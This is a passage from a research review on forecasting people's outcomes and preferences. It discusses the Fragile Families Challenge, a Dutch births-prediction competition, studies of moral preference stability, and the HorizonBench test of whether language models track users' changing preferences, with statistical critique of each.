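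The dates of historical texts are hard to verify. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. A check of one part of the corpus found 13 scans from collections of modern, copyrighted editions, which the catalogue dates had not revealed. One library labels texts by literary period, which dates the work but not its translation, and a review after training found at least 90 later texts, most of them modern translations. Searching the text for later years can also wrongly flag documents from the period, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up at most 0.38% of the corpus. The selection of sources is a separate problem, because the corpus lacks the press holdings of the Polish National Library, which refused automated access at the time.

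*TEMPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a modern model to reason as if it knew of nothing after a given date. It measures leakage as the share of claims that cite later information. This approach keeps the abilities of a modern model, but the model still has the later knowledge, which can influence a forecast without being cited.

Training from scratch produces weaker models. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43% of the questions on a school science test, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. A weak model's answers to a moral questionnaire may reflect poor comprehension of the questions rather than the values of 1913. The main tests by Luo and colleagues and by Kocur cover events, vocabulary and spelling rather than values.

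Forecasting values also requires models with several different training cutoffs. Ranke-4B, a family of models that both papers describe, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could give all of the models the same questionnaire, use the earlier models' answers to predict the last model's, and compare the error with that of a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. The test would cover 33 years instead of nine centuries, and the answers would still reflect only people whose words got into print.

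## Predicting individual lives years ahead

Forecasts for individuals can draw on much richer records than forecasts for whole countries or centuries. Some surveys follow the same families from a child's birth, and some governments link each resident's records on work, income, housing and family over decades. Researchers have used both to predict what happens to individuals three to six years later. They have mostly predicted life outcomes such as grades or births, but one of the surveys also includes questions about attitudes.

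### The Fragile Families Challenge

Much of this research began with the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, which deliberately included a high share of unmarried mothers. Researchers collected data at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15 from parents, teachers and, later, the children. Hundreds of entrants used the data up to age 9 to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. The entrants could train their models on 2,121 families, and the organisers kept back another 1,591 for final scoring.

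The scores were values of R² on the held-out families:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)².

Here y_i is the actual outcome for family i, ŷ_i is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1. Predicting the training average for every family scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

The best R² for grade point average was 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues report that the other five outcomes were also hard to predict. The winning entries did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert in the field.

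An R² of 0.2 means that a model's squared errors are a fifth smaller than those from guessing the average for everyone. The typical error shrinks by only about 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the typical error falls from 0.70 to 0.63. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to half of all people, a well-calibrated model would have an R² of about 0.2 if it gave half the population a 72% chance and the other half a 28% chance. A model this accurate could help a school decide which children to offer extra tutoring, but its predictions for individual children would still be very uncertain.

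### From six outcomes to 484

The six outcomes in the Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues looked for more predictable ones in the same study. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main data file for age 15, added 41 composite scales and two outcomes from the Challenge, and removed 1,175 unsuitable variables, many of which came from questions that only some families had to answer. They also left out two questions about whether the teenager had ever liked a girl or a boy, because they judged that models predicting sexual orientation could do harm without a foreseeable benefit.

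The inputs were more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age 9. For each outcome, the software combined two ways of rescaling the features, ten ways of selecting 1 to 50 of them, and 17 types of model, from linear regressions to neural networks. Varying the settings for each combination produced up to 15,160 models per outcome. The software selected features by how strongly each one alone was associated with the outcome, so before training began it could discard a feature that matters only in combination with another.

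With so many candidates, the highest score on any test set is partly luck, so Cantrell and colleagues used nested cross-validation. They divided the families into five groups, used four to choose a model and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. To choose each model, they split the four groups again in the same way and compared the candidates on those inner splits. The families used to score a model therefore played no part in choosing it.

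These results come from half of the sample, 2,121 of 4,242 families. Cantrell and colleagues plan to run the finished procedure once on the other half after peer review, and then on the full sample if the results from the two halves agree. The published scores are therefore provisional, but they are close to the best scores from the Challenge for the five outcomes that both studies covered.

The median R² was 0.03. R² was zero or below for 31% of the outcomes, meaning the chosen model did no better than the training average on those. The table shows a selection of outcomes, including some questions about attitudes. The last column gives the score of a regression on the single feature most strongly related to each outcome.

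| Outcome when the child is 15 | Reported by | R², full procedure | R², one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other parent | Caregiver | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | Child | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | Caregiver | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Religious faith guides caregiver's daily life | Caregiver | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Parenthood is harder than expected | Caregiver | 0.22 | 0.14 |
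| Child has ever been suspended or expelled | Caregiver | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Grade point average | Child | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Caregiver's satisfaction with life | Caregiver | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Police create more problems than they solve | Child | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Great respect for the police | Child | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Laws are made to be broken | Child | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Eviction | Caregiver | 0.04 | 0.05 |

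Eight of the ten most predictable outcomes were physical, such as height, weight and skin colour. The other two were the caregiver's marriage and the household's income.

The thousands of models improved little on the one-feature regression. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median score was 0.35. For 31% of the outcomes, the one-feature regression did better than the chosen model. That regression was among the candidates, but with samples this small, selection on the inner splits often picked a model that did worse on new families.

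The larger gain for height, 0.29, came from a weak benchmark and not from any complicated pattern in the data. The simple model was a regression that used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the simple model also reached 0.62.

Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about the teenagers, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02. Parents had answered many of the same questions in earlier waves, whereas teenagers were asked about subjects, such as dating, that had not been covered when they were nine. This cannot fully explain the gap, because parents were also more predictable on questions that were new at age 15. Adults may change less over six years than children do, though the study cannot separate this from other differences. Composite scales had a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because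 random noise in the separate answers partly cancels out when they are combined.

### Births in the Netherlands

The American study has a few thousand families, which is very little data for machine learning. In a Dutch competition, entrants could use records on the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. One part used a long-running survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. In the other, twelve teams used government registers covering about 5.9 million people, 70% of whom were available for training.

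The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines two shares. Precision P is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall R is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, which gives an F1 of 0.76.

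| Method | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated intentions | 0.64 | – |
| Language model trained on life histories written as text | – | 0.57 |
| life2vec | – | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated upper limit | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best models scored about three times as high as a regression on age, sex, existing children, partnership and education. Part of that advantage may come from the probability cutoff for predicting a birth. The regression predicted one only if the estimated probability exceeded 50%, which is rare for an event that happens to 15–22% of people. Several teams instead adjusted their cutoffs to maximise F1.

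The harder baseline was a regression on only the survey's question about whether and when people intended to have a child. It scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries did better. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the leading models without the intention questions, their scores fell substantially. The survey's other questions, on subjects such as health, work, relationships and values, did not make up for the missing answers.

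### More people, more information or a model of sequences

The survey model scored higher than the register model despite having a tiny fraction of the training data. Some of this difference comes from the samples. People who stayed in the survey were more likely to have had a child (22%, compared with 15% in the registers), and F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes. Sivak and colleagues filled in missing outcomes in the survey's training set from the registers and removed some parents from its test set to match the registers. The survey model's score then fell to 0.63 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.69), so its remaining lead could be chance. Stronger evidence comes from comparing both models' predictions of births for the same people, the survey's test group. The register model had the larger squared error, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

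Training on more people improved predictions, up to a point. The leading register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 when trained on four million people, but almost all of the improvement came from the first 100,000. The survey model's gains became small after about 1,000 people, though they could be measured only up to 1,688.

Sivak and colleagues also added the register model's predictions to the survey model as a feature, which raised the score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom this was possible. Further experiments suggested that the improvement came both from variables the survey lacked and from patterns a model can learn only from a larger sample.

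Sequence models did not improve predictions in the Dutch competition. Life2vec, which Danish researchers introduced in 2024, represents a life as a series of events, such as a new job or a move, in an artificial language. It processes the series with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. In principle it can learn from the order and timing of events, which a table of yearly features may conceal. A version of life2vec scored 0.57 in the competition, as did a large language model trained on life histories written in ordinary words. An established method that combines many decision trees scored 0.59. This is one outcome in one country, with one entry per team and limited computing time, so it does not settle how well such models work in general. Still, three very different methods scored within 0.02 of one another.

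Averaging the best models or pooling their features did not improve predictions either. In the registers, all five leading models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Errors specific to each model would mostly have affected different people, so the overlap suggests that the data lacked relevant information about these people. However, models trained on the same records can also share weaknesses.

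### Dividing the error

Some of the error in these predictions is irreducible with the given inputs, and the rest is learning error. To find the sources of both, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 families in the Challenge. They chose many of the teenagers because the winning model had predicted their grades badly.

Some of the misses came from events after age 9, which no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded. Bella, a happy child with married and employed parents, lost her father, began getting into fights and eventually left school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, but during the term covered by the later survey he was working in the basement, where he played video games. His average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

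Other misses came from information that existed by age 9 but was missing from the data or recorded only crudely. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district. Her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from a child with a mildly distant mother, and it predicted an average of 2.71, when hers was 1.25.

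Such explanations need some caution because a long interview about someone's life will usually turn up a reason for a grade that is already known, and other children may have had the same experiences and done fine. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the lead interviewer unaware of both the prediction and the grade. They also included families for whom the prediction had been about right. The interviews still cannot show how much of the total error each cause explains, and they did not produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

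Learning error grows when there are more patterns to learn from the same number of people. The Challenge data had 12,942 features. Suppose an expert could cut these to 1,000 and knew that only single features and pairs of features mattered. A linear model would still have 1,000 + (1,000 × 999)/2 = 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 families. Collecting more features can therefore reduce irreducible error while raising learning error. Adding more people reduces only learning error.

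A low score alone does not show how much of a model's error is irreducible and how much is learning error. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 and a model has an R² of 0.2, so its mean squared error is 0.8. If all of that error is irreducible, no algorithm would do better with the same inputs. But if only 0.3 is irreducible and the other 0.5 is learning error, the best possible model would have an R² of 0.7.

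A learning curve gives some indication of whether the sample is too small. If the score stops rising as the sample grows, as it did in the Dutch registers, a shortage of people is probably not the main problem. But a flat curve is evidence only about the type of model tested, which may be unable to represent the true pattern however many people it learns from. There is no such curve yet for the 484 American outcomes, though the planned run on all 4,242 families will add a second point.

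Another approach estimates the irreducible part of the error from outside knowledge, which is unusually easy for births. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on age, partnership and a fixed intention to have one. Those who had a partner and intended to have a child tried to conceive every month. Chance determined whether they conceived, when they became infertile and whether a pregnancy ended in a birth. Some partnered people who didn't intend to have a child had one through contraceptive failure. A regression then predicted the simulated births from the same three characteristics. Since only those characteristics and chance affected the births, the regression's remaining errors were due to chance.

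The simulated survey limit was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned. The best survey model scored 0.76, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of its error. The true limit is probably lower, because real couples disagree, postpone and change their minds, and luck also affects who finds a partner or loses a job. But genetic or medical data might make some of the chance events in the simulation predictable.

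The simulated limit for the registers, between 0.88 and 0.96, assumes that the model has data on everyone's intentions, which registers do not record. Two women of the same age with the same job and income and similar partners can look identical in the registers although one wants a child now and the other never will. For a model restricted to the registers, that difference is part of the irreducible error. The gap between such a model's performance and the simulated limit therefore does not measure how much a better algorithm could improve predictions.

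### The missing change of period

None of these tests is a temporal holdout, which would test a model on a later period than the one it learned from. The American study and the Dutch competition both tested models on other households from the same period. The Dutch models learned from births between 2021 and 2023, then predicted other people's births in those same years. A forecaster at the end of 2020 would have had to learn from earlier births, without knowing how the pandemic would affect people's plans.

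Individual lives are therefore hard to predict even when the training and test data come from the same period. Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system may be less accurate than they estimate, because patterns learned from one cohort may no longer hold for the next. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating their competition as the registers are updated, to see whether births become easier or harder to predict. Training a model on one period and testing it on the next would measure how much accuracy is lost to the shift itself.

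R² can also hide such a shift. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a model has an R² of 0.17 within one cohort. If every child's grade in the next cohort is 0.2 points higher and nothing else changes, the model's predictions will be 0.2 points too low on average. But the training average, which R² uses as its baseline, will also be 0.2 points too low, so R² will fall only to 0.16. A change in the relations between features and grades would lower R² more, because the model relies on those relations and the training average does not.

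### Outcomes, attitudes and averages

People's preferences may be predictable even when their lives are not. In the birth simulation, every intention is fixed and known, yet no one can predict exactly who will have a child. In the Dutch survey, 12 of 337 women who had a partner and did not expect another child had one within three years. An outcome can also be predictable for reasons that have little to do with preferences. Predictions of household income scored 0.53 in the American study, but income depends on education, health and the local economy as well as on what people want.

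The attitude questions in the American study are more relevant to forecasting preferences than the life outcomes, but they were not much easier to predict. Predictions of a caregiver's reliance on religious faith scored 0.30, well above the median for all outcomes, but predictions of the teenagers' views on police and the law scored between 0.02 and 0.12. Noise lowers these scores, because a person may answer the same question differently on another day. It is probably not the whole explanation, since a scale that combined several answers to measure the teenagers' cynicism about the law also scored only 0.06. The forecasts also ran from age 9 to 15, when people form many of their opinions for the first time, so these results may be a poor guide to how well a model could predict a 50-year-old's views at 56.

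Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's mean well even if the people in it vary widely. With an R² of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the typical error in predicting one child's grades is about 0.64 points. For the average of 400 children, it is 0.64/√400, or about 0.03, as long as the errors are independent and the model is not biased for that group. A father's death or a term in the basement hardly affects the average, because other children have good luck in the same year.

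Shifts that affect everyone do not cancel out in this way. If all grades rise by 0.2 points, the forecast for the average is off by 0.2 whether the group has 400 children or four million. The Project Implicit forecasts for 2021 to 2024 failed like this. Each monthly average rested on thousands of responses, so individual luck barely affected it, but all twelve series moved in the unexpected direction.

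A system that serves one person for years is exposed to both kinds of error. Chance events in that person's life don't average out as they would across a group, and social changes affect its predictions as they affect a national forecast. But unlike a survey with a six-year gap, it can collect new answers after a few weeks.

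## Individual preferences tracked over weeks and months

Someone who answers the same question differently a few days apart may have changed their mind or may never have had a firm view. Surveys six years apart cannot distinguish these cases, but more frequent ones might. *Moral Change or Noise?* questioned people every few days for about a week. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed another group for 13 weeks, then tested language models on simulated users whose preferences change.

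### Choosing between two kidney patients

In the first experiment, people saw descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which of them should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the organ. A session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions, an average of 45 hours apart. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

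Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice. They ranged from easy ones, in which nearly every feature favoured the same patient, to hard ones, in which four features favoured each patient. The software shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated comparisons.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their most common answer when repeatedly asked to choose between the same two patients. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, least often in the easy comparisons. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 10% of the time, two of their answers will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

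### Changed views and inconsistent answers

Response stability ignores the order of the answers, so it can't separate a changed view from inconsistency. A person who chose A in the first three sessions and B in the last two scores 0.6, and so does a person who chose A six times out of ten in no particular order. The measure also pools repeats within a session with repeats between sessions, though comparing them could have helped separate the two. Few people change their moral views within 22 minutes, so disagreement within a session is mostly inconsistency, and any extra disagreement between sessions would suggest a changed view.

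The researchers looked instead at when people were unstable. Stability was lower when a comparison was difficult for the person, meaning that their other answers implied nearly equal priority for the two patients. It was also lower among people who used many features and those who took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise. Yet random noise would also produce the link with difficulty. For a person choosing between two options, the usual model of choice in preference learning reduces to

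P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is how much more priority they give A, measured relative to their noise. At d = 3 they choose A 95% of the time, and at d = 0.5 only 62% of the time, although their preference is fixed in both cases. Something similar happens with judgments of chatbot answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated such judgments after three days. Their slight preferences were so much less consistent than their strong ones that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones.

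A person may change their answer without having made a mistake or abandoned an earlier view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates genuine preferences from non-attitudes, where a person has no basis for preferring either option, and from constructed preferences, where several considerations matter and the person weighs them afresh each time. It also lists measurement artefacts, which come from how the question is asked. A kidney comparison with four features on each side seems likely to produce constructed preferences, so someone's answer could change between Monday and Thursday because they weighed the features differently.

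A second measure, model stability, compares whole patterns of choice. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each person's answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. The score is the agreement beyond chance,

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and p_exp is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two models of a person who hasn't changed will still disagree somewhat. But that error alone gives no reason for agreement to fall as the sessions get further apart. It did fall, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions. This is better evidence of real change than the repeated answers provide,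 but it is a weak relation.

The researchers then split people at the median of each measure:

| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | The same, starting from a wider spread of features |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
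| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Kept using many features, with large changes in their weights |

The growing reliance on one feature could mean that people were working out what they thought, or that they were tired and taking a shortcut. The researchers point out that the choices alone don't show which it was, and that an AI system should probably follow a change that comes from thinking and ignore one that comes from tiredness.

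For the last group, the researchers report that the shift in feature weights grew over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. However, their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase, even for someone who answers at random. This group also answered faster than the people with unstable answers and a stable model, which could be a sign of inattention.

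The researchers suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. They tried a simple version of this by asking participants who finished all five sessions to rate the features and describe their strategy. Those with the most stable answers relied on few features but reported that more mattered, so researchers would need to check stated reasons against choices.

### Predicting later sessions

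The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict the answers. The first is a pairwise-preference network, which gives each patient a priority score and uses the difference between the two scores as d in the formula above, as reward models in RLHF commonly do. The second is a supervised network that predicts the choice without scoring each patient. They trained a separate network of each kind for every participant, using 80% of that person's answers. The third is GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's answers, with the differences between the patients written as text.

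The pairwise network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher among people who were unstable on both measures than among those who were stable on both. GPT-2's gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups. The researchers see this as a limit of training one model on a whole population's answers.

These tests held out a random part of each person's answers, so they were not temporal holdouts. To test prediction over time, the researchers trained the two personal networks on one session and scored them on the later ones, in batches of ten answers. They left out GPT-2 because one person's answers from one session were too few to fine-tune it. They estimated how the error rate changed with the logarithm of the number of questions since training. The table gives the slopes of this relationship, calculated from the published regression coefficients.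 A positive slope means the error rate grew.

| Group | Pairwise, trained on session 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Supervised, trained on session 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable on both | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Only answers stable | −0.001 | 0.006 | 0.025 | −0.005 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Only model stable | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
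| Unstable on both | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.039 |

The error grew in 28 of the 32 settings. It fell slightly in the other four, and some of the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who were unstable on both measures, the pairwise network got significantly worse after training on session 1, 3 or 4, but not after session 2.

The error rate of the pairwise network trained on the first session rose modestly over time. With natural logarithms, the rate for the group unstable on both measures was about 27% ten questions after training and about 31% after 240 questions, the equivalent of four sessions. For the group stable on both, it rose from about 15% to 17%. The error rate therefore depended much more on a person's inconsistency than on the passage of a week.

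Even this growth in error may not all be due to changing views. Models trained on session 4 could be tested only on session 5, so their slopes show errors increasing within a single sitting. The largest slope in the table, 0.039, is one of these, and it is more likely to come from tiredness than from moral change. The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The first regression has 28,219 observations, far more than 404 people could supply in separate batches of ten, so the batches must overlap, but the regression treats them as independent.

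### Ratings before and after planned events

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart. Each time, people rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as helping others at personal cost. People also described something new that they expected to experience in the next two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it, and rated these before and after the experience. The study collected 83,024 ratings of both kinds in total.

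To measure the effect of events, Li and colleagues used 470 that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings. They counted an event as followed by a large change if between two and five of its six ratings moved by at least 3 points. This happened after 17.5% of the events, or about 82 of them. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Smallest change counted | Share of events | Average number of ratings that changed | Average size of those changes |
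|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

The count leaves out events after which only one rating, or all six, moved that far. The large changes in the events it includes make up about 8% (0.175 × 2.61 / 6) of all the ratings linked to the 470 events. Most preferences that people considered relevant to an event therefore moved little or moderately.

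The participants were also an unusual group. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and almost all had a university degree. People who rate things for a living may answer more carefully or more quickly than others.

### How much of the movement is noise

For comparison, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the same General Social Survey questions twice, also two weeks apart. People repeated their answer 79.5% of the time, and on questions with ordered answers, their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.76. Some of the disagreement may be real change, so treating all of it as noise could overestimate the noise.

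Suppose the ratings in the event study are equally reliable and vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If nothing has really changed, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of

1.7 × √(2 × (1 − 0.76)) ≈ 1.2 points.

If the differences are normally distributed and rounded to whole points, about 3% of ratings would then move by 3 points or more. If the six ratings also vary independently, two to five of them would move that much after fewer than 2% of events, so this noise would explain only a small part of the 17.5%. It would explain far more of the smaller changes, because about 35% of events would pass the 2-point threshold through noise alone, compared with the 45.7% observed.

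Careless answers are a more serious worry because they produce large jumps. Two random ratings on a seven-point scale differ by 3 points or more 41% of the time. A person who answered at random would show a large change after about 77% of events, so random answers from 23% of people could account for the whole 17.5%. The surveys contained attention checks, and such a high share seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still inflate the figure.

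Events that never happened would be a better control. If preferences linked to a cancelled trip changed as much as those linked to a trip that went ahead, taking the trip would not explain the change. Li and colleagues recorded which events people cancelled or postponed, but excluded them from their estimate and reported no rate for them. They have released the ratings, so other researchers could make the comparison.

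### People's forecasts of themselves

At each survey except the last, participants also forecast how they would rate the 52 recurring preferences in every remaining survey, up to twelve weeks ahead. The paper doesn't report how accurate these forecasts were or whether assuming no change would have been more accurate. Li and colleagues note that the data could be used to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

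In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) compared people's forecasts of how they would change with the outcomes. They asked 155 students to rate their personality and values, predict their ratings a year later, and rate themselves again after the year had passed. A second study followed 203 graduating students for four months. On average, people underestimated how much they would change and overestimated how much they would improve.

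For personality in the first study, about half of the students ended with a lower net score and half with a higher one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Students whose score fell | Students whose score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Average change predicted | +3.6 | +7.7 |
| Average actual change | −12.3 | +13.1 |
| Average miss of the students' forecasts | 15.9 | 5.3 |
| Average miss of persistence | 12.3 | 13.1 |

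Persistence, the forecast of no change, was more accurate than the students' own forecasts for those whose scores fell and less accurate for those whose scores rose. Individual errors can cancel out in these group averages, but they don't cancel out in the mean squared error, which can be calculated from the published standard deviations and test statistics. Over all 155 students, it is about 291 for their own forecasts and 294 for persistence. Both correspond to a typical error of about 17 points, so the students' knowledge of themselves gave them practically no advantage.

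Noise also contributes to the finding that people underestimate change. Actual change is the difference between ratings from two occasions, so it includes the noise of both, whereas people made their prediction and their current rating in the same sitting. Even someone who stayed the same would appear to have changed more than they predicted. Molouki and colleagues found that people underestimated change on every measure except a ten-item personality scale. In a separate sample, this scale had a two-week retest correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for their shorter personality measure. The ten-item scale may have been the exception because a more reliable scale leaves less room for spurious change.

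### Simulated users and outdated preferences

Li and colleagues used the human ratings to set how often and how strongly preferences change in simulated users. Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, generated 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. Sometimes a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences, though they may show in later conversations.

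One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she likes to get emotional support through stories. Her restaurant then burns down and is rebuilt, and she wins a heritage award. By late November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model under test must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, reflective questions, a list of quick tips, and plain sympathy. All five suit the moment, but only the plan matches her current preference, while the story matches the one she had in September.

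The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and the preference has changed in 59% of them. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

The outdated option makes it possible to distinguish failure to update from other errors. If a model spread its wrong answers evenly over the four wrong options, 25% of them would be the outdated one. All 25 models chose it more often than that, with an average of 29.2%. The average was 38.2% on questions from o3, 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The excess therefore comes almost entirely from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. The 25% baseline also assumes that the wrong options are equally plausible. A better baseline would be how often a model chooses the outdated option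 without seeing the history.

Another sign of failed updating is more consistent but small. Models answered 25.1% of questions correctly when a preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't, and the gap was similar for all three sources. The gap widened to 5.7 points in a version where the relevant preference had come up within the previous two weeks, so difficulty remembering distant conversations doesn't fully explain the models' trouble with change. But they did badly even on preferences that had never changed, so failure to update accounts for only a small part of their low scores.

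### What filtering does to the scores

The low scores also come from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed 45,006 candidate questions to five language models without the history, and kept the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the wording of the replies, which makes the test a better measure of whether a model uses the history. But it also selects questions on which a model that doesn't use the history tends to choose a wrong reply.

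Suppose a model gets the answer from the history on 10% of questions and guesses on the rest. On ordinary five-choice questions, it would score 10% + 90%/5 = 28%. If its guesses always followed the misleading cues that fooled the five filter models, it would score only 10%. This could explain why GPT-5 scored 15.4%, below chance, even on preferences that hadn't changed. Four of the filter models were also among the 25 models, but the main results hold without them.

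Li and colleagues tested a looser filter, which kept items that a majority of the five models failed. Average accuracy with this filter was 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. A score of 52.8% therefore doesn't mean the model would misjudge nearly half of a real user's preferences. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative, and the accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences remained at 2.5 points with the looser filter.

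The benchmark also has an artificially high proportion of changed preferences. More than half of its questions involve one, whereas in the human study, large changes affected roughly one in twelve ratings linked to an event. An assistant that kept relying on old preferences would do worse on the benchmark than with most real users.

The benchmark's answers are also open to some doubt. For 60 questions, three people read the life-event conversation and the old preference, then tried to infer the new one. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.7% of them, and all three did on 70%. So people can usually infer the answer the benchmark expects, but a real restaurant owner might reasonably still want stories after winning an award.

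### Stating the change

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, two of the newest models, were not among the 25. Li and colleagues used them to find out whether the difficulty lies in finding the relevant conversations or in drawing the right conclusion from them. They took 200 questions about changed preferences and compared several inputs:

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
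| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, although it cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300. Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference improved accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests that the models often had the evidence in their input but failed to infer the change.

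The evidence that failed inference explains the errors is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised the model's accuracy by 17 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing an email inbox made no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence 4.6, so much of the gain may not depend on what the added sentence said. Even for GPT-6 Astra, failed inference isn't the whole explanation, because the model still got half of the questions wrong after the user had stated the answer.

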